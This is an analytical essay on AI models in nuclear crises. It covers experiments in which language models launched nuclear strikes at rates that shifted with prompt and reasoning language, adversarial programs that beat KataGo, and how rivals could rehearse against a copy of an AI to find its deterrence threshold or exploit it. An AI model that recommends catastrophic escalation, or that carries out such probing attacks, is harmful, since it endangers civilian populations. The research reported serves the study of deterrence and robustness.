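The language of the prompt can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent had nine models advise a country in the last round of a contest over resources. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, without mentioning civilians or morality.

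Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was winning comfortably. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When only a launch could avoid defeat, it launched at least 90% of the time in every language. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in nearly every run, regardless of language.

Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the model's reasoning by specifying in the prompt which language Claude should think in. Claude's side was again winning comfortably.

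| Prompt language | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of reasoning made most of the difference. Telling Claude to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, even though its prompt was already in English. An operator who added that instruction to keep records tidy could have more than doubled the chance of a nuclear strike.

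Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims, though the models never mentioned Hiroshima. The opponent couldn't retaliate, so the experiment tested the models' peacefulness and does not show that a threat would work better in Japanese.

### Stable styles over thousands of decisions

The best evidence for consistency comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), in which models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions against each other and against simple programs.

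Each model had a recognisable style. After an opponent had exploited it, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated again 16% of the time in matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round, and 19% when that chance was 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 3% and 2% of the time, respectively. Neither model's next move was certain, but the proportions were fairly steady. These results are compatible with the disagreement between runs in the nuclear benchmark.

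The two models reacted differently when the researchers raised the chance of the game ending to 75%. Gemini's overall cooperation rate, which had been 85% and 77%, fell to 2%. GPT-4o mini's rose from 87% to 96%, and Gemini and the other defectors eliminated the model.

Gemini's behaviour changed more, but its rule was more consistent. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, cooperating is worthwhile only if the match has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round. That chance was 90%, then 75%, then 25%, and Gemini stopped cooperating once it fell below 50%, as the calculator in the simple model would. Extrapolating from its earlier cooperation rate would have produced a badly wrong prediction. However, the researchers ran each condition only once, and the players knew the exact payoffs, which nobody does in a real crisis.

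Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* suggests that the direction in which a model's behavior shifts when the game changes may be easier to predict than how often it attacks. Over 320 games, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 33% of Claude Sonnet's. Yet no model became more peaceful on average when a third player was added, or more warlike when players could exchange messages. None of Claude's two-player games ended in war when the game's length was unknown, but all of them did when it was known.

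GPT-5.2 shows how hard it is to predict a model's behavior in one setting from its behavior in another. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, launched nearly every time in Touchent's contest, and became far more aggressive under a deadline in Payne's tournament. A rule of using nuclear weapons when defeat is close or punishment is unlikely could roughly explain all three results. But anyone who had seen only the benchmark would have predicted the other two wrongly.

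### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of unpredictability is sampling, the element of chance in how software picks each word. Developers control it with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software picks words in proportion to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely word. Shrivastava and colleagues found that lower temperatures made advice more consistent, but the answers differed in meaning even at 0.2.

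Setting the temperature to 0 does not completely remove chance. Commercial servers process many users' requests in batches, and as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. When the company used software whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

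These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a close decision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they matter most for words with a probability between 20% and 80%, and hardly at all for words that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in models that reason before answering, a small difference in an early word can lead to a different line of argument.

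A deployer that runs its own computers can remove all of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from doing so, which a military could probably tolerate. But repeatability is only the first kind of predictability. Suppose a model attacks in 55% of sampled runs. At temperature 0 it would give the same answer every time, perhaps the less common one, because the software picks the most likely word at each step, not the most likely decision. A slightly different briefing might still reverse that answer.

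Wording is harder to control because every crisis brings new reports and new messages from the enemy, even if the deployer fixes the instructions and the language of reasoning. When Shrivastava and colleagues reworded their prompt without changing its meaning and set the temperature to 0, the answers varied about as much as they did with one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.2. No setting removes this variation, though it is smaller than the variation ordinary sampling causes.

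The order of the options had only a small effect in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, but in arms control, where there were two options, Llama picked whichever came second 65% of the time. A deployer can deal with this by shuffling the options, asking several times and taking the majority answer. With five runs, a model that favours one answer 85% of the time would return it as the majority answer 97% of the time. If the split is 55 to 45, the less favoured answer would win the majority 41% of the time.

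Model updates can change a model's style. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63% of the time in prisoner's dilemma matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round, compared with 85% for its successor. Payne sees striking parallels between the models' personalities in that study and in his 2026 tournament, though the 2025 Claude was the most forgiving of the three models and its successor won by exploiting GPT-5.2's restraint. A deployer with its own copy of a model can keep it unchanged, but one that rents a model may have to accept the supplier's updates. A government can also replace the model, as the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic shows. Foreign intelligence services, which can study a president for years, might not know that the AI had changed.

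### People are inconsistent too

None of this makes AI less predictable than a human leader, because people also contradict themselves. Daniel Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that experienced radiologists contradict themselves about 20% of the time when they see the same chest X-ray twice. In another study, software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, and their answers differed by 71% on average.

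Wording affects people's decisions too. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72% chose one programme when told it would save 200 people for certain, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die, although the outcome was the same. In 2014 Albert Costa and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

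These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's, because a radiologist chooses between two verdicts and the models chose among five options. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, whereas a model starts each run with no memory of the last. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers and recommend that later researchers do so. No one has tested how consistently heads of government respond when the same nuclear crisis is repeated.

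### Setting a threat against an uncertain target

To deter an AI, a government has to make punishment seem likely enough that the AI holds back. Suppose the threshold is usually a 10% chance of punishment, but the wording of the AI's briefing can move it anywhere from 5% to 30%. If the government knew the wording, a 12% chance might be enough. Otherwise it has to make punishment seem more than 30% likely, which could mean moving forces in ways that look like preparations for an attack. The AI might then stop believing that restraint would keep it safe.

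A stronger threat would not prevent errors unrelated to it. If a model consistently attacked in 5% of runs, however likely punishment was, the chance of at least one attack over 20 separate decisions would be 64%, and a single attack can start a war. Denial offers better protection against such errors, because air defences work just as well against an attack ordered by mistake. The experiments on repeatability did not vary the chance of retaliation, so we don't know how much of the variation a stronger threat would remove.

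Testing a copy of the AI in advance would help predict its decisions, though it takes many runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, five runs without an attack are consistent with a true attack rate of up to 45%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 runs without an attack. The tester would also need the right version of the model, its instructions and something close to the real briefing. An adversary with all of these could tailor its threats much more precisely and look for situations in which the AI would give way.

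## Can an adversary exploit a predictable AI?

An AI that backs down whenever punishment seems more than 10% likely is easy to deter from invading a neighbour, but also easy to coerce into giving up territory. It weighs the risk of punishment against what is at stake, so the same threat works whether it is meant to protect the neighbour's port or to make the AI's country hand over its own. A government might therefore like its rivals to use deterrable AI but be much less keen to use it itself.

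### Blackmail with a known threshold

Suppose an AI controls a port worth 10 to its side, and a rival threatens an attack that would cause a loss of 90 unless the AI hands the port over. The simple model still applies, with refusing in place of attacking, the port as B and the loss from the rival's attack as C, so the AI again gives in once the risk passes 10%. At an 11% risk of attack, for example, refusing is worth 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1, and the AI gives up the port. Smaller demands have a lower threshold, about 5% for something worth 5. A rival that knows this can win any concession worth less than B by creating only an 11% risk, and it never has to carry out the attack because the AI gives in every time.

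Now suppose the rival knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 5% and 20%, with each value equally likely. A demand that carries the same 11% risk of war now succeeds 40% of the time. If the rival would gain 10 from the port and lose 90 in a war, the demand gains it 4 on average. But there is a 6.6% chance that the AI refuses and war follows, which is an average loss of about 6, so the rival would do better not to demand the port.

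Secrecy doesn't protect the AI from a rival that can create a 21% risk, because that is above every threshold in the range. Secrecy helps only when the rival would struggle to make larger risks believable. This is probably common, since few demands are worth a major war to the side making them.

### Advances kept below a red line

An adversary can also exploit an AI's threats by advancing in steps that each seem too small to punish. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper. Strategists call this "salami tactics". Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of cutting off his rivals like slices of salami.

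A slice between states is usually a small fait accompli, which the other side must accept or fight to reverse. Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II* lists Maass's examples, including China's bases in the Spratly Islands and Russia's actions against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Maass argues that the method is more attractive when retaliation would be very damaging and when the expanding state can calm fears that it will take more.

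Suppose an AI guards a province worth 50. Its side would lose 20 by fighting, so the AI is ordered to fight only over a loss greater than 20. A rival takes the province in ten slices worth 5 each. The AI never fights, although it would have fought if the rival had tried to take the whole province at once.

Human governments have the same problem, but their thresholds are less clear. Schelling points out that every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, and that even this threshold is usually unclear. A state that probes for it can therefore go too far. He thinks the Soviet Union did so in Cuba, and that the Korean War may have begun as a probe that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold. A rival that had learned an AI's exact threshold would not run that risk.

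The AI's developers could tell it to add the slices together and fight once the total passes 20. Software might do this better than a succession of ministers who have each got used to the previous slice. But a known limit on the total is still a red line, so the rival could take four slices and stop.

Schelling suggests an occasional "booby trap placed at random", meaning a reputation for sometimes reacting when there was no need to. If the rival gains 5 from a slice and loses 90 in a fight, taking a slice is worthwhile only when the chance of a fight is below 5 / 95, or about 5.3%. A 6% chance that the AI will fight over each slice should then deter the rival from taking any. But the rival might misjudge that chance. If it took all ten slices anyway, the probability of war would be 46%, and the war would begin over a slice worth 5.

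### Repeated extortion and the chain-store paradox

A sensible AI would also consider what happens after it gives in. If surrendering the port led to further demands that made it lose another 20, its threshold would rise from 10% to 30%, just as audience costs raise a leader's. This should help the AI resist extortion, but it can fail when the extortionist knows exactly what the AI wants.

The economist Reinhard Selten identified the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). A chain store faces 20 potential competitors, each in a different town, who decide in turn whether to enter the market. A price war would hurt both sides, and the store would lose less by sharing the market. Still, it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

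But in the last town there is no later competitor to scare off, so the store will share the market there. The 19th competitor can work out that the store has no reason to fight in its town either, because fighting would not change what happens in the 20th. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first, so all 20 competitors enter and the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he did not expect well-informed people to behave this way. If an extortionist who knew an AI's goals made 20 demands, an AI that reasoned this way would give in to all of them.

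A little doubt about the store's motives changes the result. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, supposed that the store might be a "strong" type that benefits from fighting. In their example, a competitor gains half a unit if the store shares the market and loses half a unit if it fights, and competitors initially see a 10% chance that the store is strong. Even a weak store would fight early on, because backing down once would reveal its weakness to every later competitor. Competitors expect this, so the first 17 of 20 stay away. If the initial chance were 1%, the first 14 would still stay away. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise found that fighting early challengers can be rational because of the reputation it creates.

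Human leaders create this doubt without trying, since nobody can rule out that a president is unusually stubborn or vindictive. An AI's rivals may have much less doubt if they have read its instructions or tested a copy. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) models what happens when challengers receive outside information about the defender after every round, whatever the defender does. If the information is weak, the defender still deters early challengers when the series of rounds is long enough. If the information is strong enough and fighting is costly enough, a defender that starts with a poor reputation is challenged immediately, however many rounds remain. The model is about firms, but test results from a copy of an AI would be this kind of outside information.

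Selten's argument also needs a last round that everyone can foresee, and relations between states rarely have one. Inspection can also favour the defender. In Dilmé and Kolb's model, nobody challenges a defender that is certain to fight, so a government whose AI did ignore extortion would want its rivals to inspect the AI.

### Rehearsing against a copy

If a copy is perfectly consistent, an adversary can find its threshold to within one percentage point in seven tests. The adversary describes a crisis with a 50% chance of punishment and sees whether the copy backs down. It then tries 25% or 75%, depending on the result, and keeps halving the remaining range. If the copy's responses vary as described in the previous section, the adversary would have to repeat each test many times, but the copy wouldn't get tired or suspicious, and its owner might never learn of the tests.

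Rehearsal can also uncover weaknesses that the AI's developers don't know about. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human professional. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a copy that did not change. The attacker could check how KataGo would respond to any position but could not see the numbers inside it.

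An AI trained to attack the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it at superhuman settings. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won against KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An AI commander fooled in this way would not recognise that it was in danger.

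Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. Deeper search helped only partly. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games with a search that would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

An adversary will usually have access to a model related to a military AI, such as the commercial model it was built from, rather than the AI itself. Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker on two other superhuman Go programs, which it had never practised against, and it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Attacks seem to carry over much better when a person understands why they work.

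Efforts to fix KataGo have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

| Defence | Best result for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Practising on examples of the attack | Won 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender | Won 90% of games |
| Building a Go program on a different type of neural network | Won 78% of games |

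The first defence had reduced the original attacker's win rate to zero, but retraining the attacker took only 8% of the computing used for the defence. Most of the successful new attacks still involved a ring of stones. KataGo's developer says in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* that these attacks exploit variants of one weakness, and that the number of possible variants is enormous.

Blocking each known attack took little computing, however. In the nine-round defence, the researchers used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to train the defender against them. A government that tested attacks on its own AI could therefore remove many weaknesses before an adversary found them, although the adversary would need only one that the government had missed.

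More recent work on other games is similarly mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that learned Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by playing itself. Opponents trained specifically to beat it won about 1 unit a round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training a program against other players, rather than alone, generally made it harder to exploit, but a dedicated opponent still learned to beat every program tested in more than half of games. An exploiter may not even need a copy of its target to practice against, since *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a program that learns from earlier hands how to take advantage of a weak opponent in two simplified forms of poker.

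An adversary would get much less practice in a real crisis than in any of these games. KataGo's attacker played on the same board every time, while a rival government would have to guess an AI's instructions and briefings. Payne's tournament suggests that a wrong guess could be disastrous. Rivals gained from GPT-5.2's restraint until a deadline changed its behaviour.

### Protection through randomness

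Randomness can protect an AI even from an opponent who has a perfect copy of it. Suppose an AI has one warship, which can guard either a port worth 10 or an airfield worth 5, and a raider can attack either one. The raider captures the target if it is unguarded and gets nothing if it is guarded. If the AI always guards the port, the raider takes the airfield and the AI loses 5.

If the AI instead chooses at random, guarding the port two-thirds of the time and the airfield the rest, an attack on the port gains the raider an average of 1/3 × 10, or about 3.3. An attack on the airfield gains the same amount, 2/3 × 5. The AI's average loss falls to about 3.3 whichever target the raider attacks.

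Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player game of pure conflict with a limited number of options, each side has a strategy, often a mixed one, that guarantees it the best average result it can get against a perfect opponent. The raider gains nothing from knowing the two-thirds figure, as long as it can't predict the individual choices. But ordinary software calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, so a raider with a copy of the AI and the same starting value would know where the ship was going.

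The raid is a game of pure conflict because whatever one side gains the other loses. A nuclear crisis is not, because there is an outcome that both sides dread. Suppose two states can each stand firm or give way:

- If one stands firm and the other gives way, the first gains 10 and the second loses 10.
- If both give way, nothing changes.
- If both stand firm, they go to war and each loses 90.

If both states choose at random and each stands firm one time in nine, standing firm and giving way are both worth −1.1, so neither state can do better by changing its odds. But both will stand firm and go to war in one crisis out of 81, and over 50 crises the chance of at least one war is 46%.

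A simple rule that both states know would work better. If the state that already holds the disputed ground always stands firm and the other always gives way, there is no war. Neither state has a reason to break the rule, because giving way means losing 10 and war means losing 90. A state that holds the ground in half of its crises would average zero, which is better than losing an average of 1.1 per crisis.

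Payne's tournament offers a little evidence about the effects of unpredictability. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with more than 70% for the other two models. Payne acknowledges that this kept its opponents uncertain, but Gemini won only four of its 12 games against other models, the fewest of the three. Its unpredictability may not explain that result, since there were so few games.

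### When predictability keeps the peace

The rule about disputed ground shows how predictability can help both sides. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by landing troops on an island and lose 90 if the AI fought back. The AI is certain to fight, but the rival puts the chance at only 5%, so it lands and a war begins. If the rival had known the AI's rule, it would not have landed.

A known rule can also reassure an adversary. In the earlier example of pre-emption, a state did better to strike first if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 30%. If inspectors from that state could test the enemy's AI and confirm that it never attacks first, the state's estimate should fall well below 30%, and it would do better to wait.

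Predictability can therefore promote stability or help a coercer, depending on the adversary's best response to the rule it has learned. If the AI always sinks warships that enter its harbour, the adversary does best to keep out. But if an equally predictable AI always abandons the harbour once the risk of an attack passes 10%, the adversary does best to create an 11% risk.

A government would ideally tell its rivals what its AI will defend and that it won't strike first, while hiding how much risk the AI will bear before it gives way. This may be difficult, because a rival with a working copy of the AI can test for both. Hiding the limit also has a drawback. If a rival expects the AI to give way at an 11% risk, but the AI's threshold is 20%, the AI will refuse. The rival may then have to choose between backing down and carrying out its threat.

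## Why might a state want an AI that cannot be deterred?

If opponents know how much risk will make a government's AI back down, they can extort the government by threatening that much. The government could prevent this by building an AI that gives threats no weight, which could also make the government's own threats easier to believe. An opponent can expect a president who threatens nuclear war to hesitate, because the president could die in it, but has no such reason to expect hesitation from a machine that ignores retaliation.

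The government that deploys an AI partly decides how easily the AI can be deterred. If rivals know the government's choice, they may change their behavior long before the AI has to decide anything.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather swerve than crash, so each tries to convince the other that they won't swerve. A driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, because only the other driver could then prevent a crash. Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by giving up options in this way, which strategists call tying hands.

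Leaders have usually made it harder, but not impossible, for themselves to back down. They make public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, put missiles on alert or let officers in the field decide when to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated some authority to launch nuclear weapons. They also describe Schelling's example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both. The other may then give in to avoid an accident.

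But unless a launch is accidental, someone still has to order it or carry it out, and that person may refuse. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general who was there recalled that Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. An opponent who knew this might have doubted that Brezhnev would ever start a nuclear war.

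Handing the launch decision to a computer would remove that doubt. Dan Reiter, a political scientist quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, calls this perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands, because a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

### Appointing an agent with different goals

Economists call a similar idea strategic delegation. A principal, such as a company's owner, can sometimes do better by appointing an agent whose goals differ from the principal's own. In the 1980s John Vickers, and separately Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, showed how this could work when two firms compete.

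Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 15 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 3 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 4 units and earns 16. But if one owner publicly promises a large enough bonus for sales, that firm's manager will sell 6 units. The rival then does best to cut back to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The first firm's owner gains by having a manager who cares too much about sales.

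The same reasoning applies to the nuclear crisis described earlier, in which each of two states can stand firm or give way. One government could hand the decision to an AI and tell it to give weight to winning the dispute but almost none to the damage from a war.

| Government's AI | Rival | Result for the government | Result for the rival | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | Gives way | 10 | −10 | 10 |
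| Gives way | Gives way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives way | Stands firm | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Stands firm | Stands firm | −90 | −90 | −5 |

The government would give way to a rival that was certain to stand firm, because it would lose 10 by giving way and 90 in a war. The AI values a war at −5 and giving way at −10, so it stands firm whatever the rival does. A rival that understands this must choose between losing 10 by giving way and losing 90 in a war, so it gives way and the government gains 10.

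The rival doesn't have to be sure that the AI is real. Suppose it thinks the AI might be real, and expects the government to give way if it is not. Standing firm then gains the rival 10 if the AI is a bluff and loses it 90 if the AI is real. The rival does better to give way once it thinks the chance that the AI is real is above 20%.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Special rockets would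 then fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet insiders disagree about whether the system could also launch without that official. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed many of them for the Pentagon as the Cold War ended, and reported the results in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told the interviewers in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets without anyone pushing a button. He said this would have made President Carter's plan to target Soviet leaders futile. Asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, he replied that it was switched off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

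Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said the following year that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but the armed forces had never built it. In the account Hines and colleagues recorded, the head of the general staff had rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, the same officer who had described it as working. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said the trigger was deployed for use in a crisis.

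There is much less doubt that some form of Perimeter exists. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Its capabilities remain secret. Ryabikhin mentions claims that it relies on AI software but describes them as unconfirmed.

If Perimeter was meant to commit the Soviet Union to retaliating, keeping it secret made little sense, because a commitment can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but does not tell the Americans in time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film's complaint about this secrecy.

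Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives two reasons why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. One was fear that the United States would find a way to disable it. The more important one, according to two of his sources, was that the Soviets built Perimeter to restrain themselves. Korobushin said that radar could confirm an attack only about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate would have to decide within those minutes, perhaps in response to a false alarm. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

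On this account, Perimeter made the Soviet Union less likely to launch by mistake. It also supported a threat that opponents already found fairly easy to believe, which was to retaliate against a nuclear attack. It is therefore weak evidence that automation could help a state seize territory or force concessions.

### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested that more aggressive use in three survey experiments. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

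In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected that NATO had crossed this red line. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second added that the automatic launch system was switched on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated system thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They were also more willing to back down, with 20.0% strongly opposed to crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, 42% to 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version.

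The second experiment, in February 2024, used about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording. The scenario no longer included the claim that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, since someone might be able to override a real system. Participants again found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat more willing to back down, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

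The third experiment surveyed 117 members of the British parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. That is only ten or eleven MPs, but a difference this large would be unlikely if automation had no effect. Yet the MPs found the automated threat no more credible, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions.

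Automation made the threat more credible to both samples of the public but not to MPs. It clearly increased willingness to back down in the first and third experiments but not in the second. Schwartz and Horowitz call the results somewhat inconsistent.

Participants had also read an earlier version in which Putin issued a vague warning without mentioning nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, MPs' willingness to back down rose by 0.39 points when a human-controlled nuclear threat replaced the vague warning, and by only another 0.18 when the threat was automated. A leader could therefore get most of the effect by making an explicit nuclear threat, without the risks of automating it.

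### Why the MPs backed down

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more credible. One is that the MPs may have judged both threats equally credible but felt less sure of their judgment about the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer as they would with a person. Some may then have preferred the limited loss of backing down to an unknown risk of nuclear war.

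This explanation fits people better than it fits the calculating AI described earlier, which would treat a vague 39% and a precise 39% alike. Automation could still deter such an AI more effectively if the automated system threatened a larger loss, for example by launching many weapons where Putin would launch one.

The other, political explanation is that MPs may have felt they could more easily offer voters an unprecedented machine as an excuse for backing down. An AI that did not worry about voters would not need that excuse. Both explanations are speculative, because the survey did not ask the MPs for their reasons.

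In the first experiment, participants who read about the machine also thought Russia was over 13 points more likely to use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO did not cross the line. This could weaken the threat, which also needs an assurance that holding back will avert an attack. Taken at face value, automation made crossing the line and holding back look more dangerous by about the same amount. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of an accident could help Russia by making its opponents back down, but it gives NATO a reason to stay out only if staying out would persuade Russia to switch the machine off. The MPs did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely.

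The experiments tested how people respond to threats from a machine, so they show why a state might want an AI that cannot be deterred. They do not show whether an AI would be undeterrable, because they did not test how a machine responds to threats. Participants also knew for certain that the system was on, which real governments probably would not.

### A rule would tie hands better than a language model

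The survey called Russia's system AI, but the system followed a fixed rule that would not account for the costs of nuclear war. A language model in charge of Russia's missiles could read NATO's warnings, consider the likely retaliation and decide not to fire. Rivals might count on that restraint, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's tournament. A government that wanted to commit itself to firing would have to train the restraint out of the model and then convince its rivals that it had succeeded. A short, simple rule would probably work better, because outsiders could understand it and no argument could change it.

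But a false alarm can trigger a simple rule. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. A machine that launched on early-warning data alone, like the one in the survey, could have started a nuclear war that night. Perimeter waited for explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, so a faulty satellite signal was less likely to trigger it. RAND still lists Perimeter falsely indicating an attack as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear conflict.

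### Making a rival believe it

Michael Katz showed in 1991 that the benefits of strategic delegation can disappear if the other side can't observe the agent's contract. An owner who secretly paid a manager a bonus for sales would not persuade a rival to cut production.

An AI's instructions are even harder to verify than a contract. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government is unlikely to share the code of a launch system, because an enemy might find a flaw in it. Even if inspectors saw the code, they could not be sure the government would leave it unchanged. Rivals would also know that a government has good reason to lie, since a convincing bluff offers the advantages of automation without the danger.

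A government could try to overcome these doubts by demonstrating the system, or by announcing it so publicly that being caught in a lie would be humiliating. Rivals might also find the claim easier to believe if the government was losing a war or was known to distrust its own officers. Intercepting orders to activate the system would probably persuade them more than any announcement.

A state can switch on such a machine too late to deter an attack, even if the threat is believable. If NATO's aircraft were already on their way when Putin switched on the system, NATO would have to receive the news, believe it and recall the aircraft before the machine detected them. If humans were in control, both sides could use that time to negotiate.

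### When both sides build one

Strategic delegation works best when only one side does it. In the two-firm example, if both owners choose the bonuses that suit them best, each firm sells 4.8 units and earns about 11.5, less than the 16 it would earn if neither paid a bonus. The firms still make a profit, but two governments that each put an undeterrable AI in charge would end up in the last row of the table, in a war where each loses 90.

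A government that thinks its rival may already have such a machine should therefore hesitate. Suppose a government that builds an undeterrable AI gains 10 if its rival has none and loses 90 if its rival has one. A government that doesn't build one gains nothing if its rival has none and loses 10 if its rival has one. Building the AI is then worthwhile only if the chance that the rival already has one is below one in nine, or about 11%. The two governments are still playing chicken, but they now play it earlier, when they decide whether to build.

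If rival states keep their undeterrable AIs secret, conflict is more likely because neither side knows that it should stop. Speed also raises the risk. Automated trading contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a government could not undo a nuclear strike.

### Why leaders keep their hands on the wheel

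Most governments have so far avoided this kind of automation, partly because of the danger of accidents. Horowitz argues that leaders also generally want to avoid committing themselves in advance to escalate, so that they can control any use of nuclear weapons. Armed forces also like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons and to test new systems thoroughly. While the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of the air force's nuclear units said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions.

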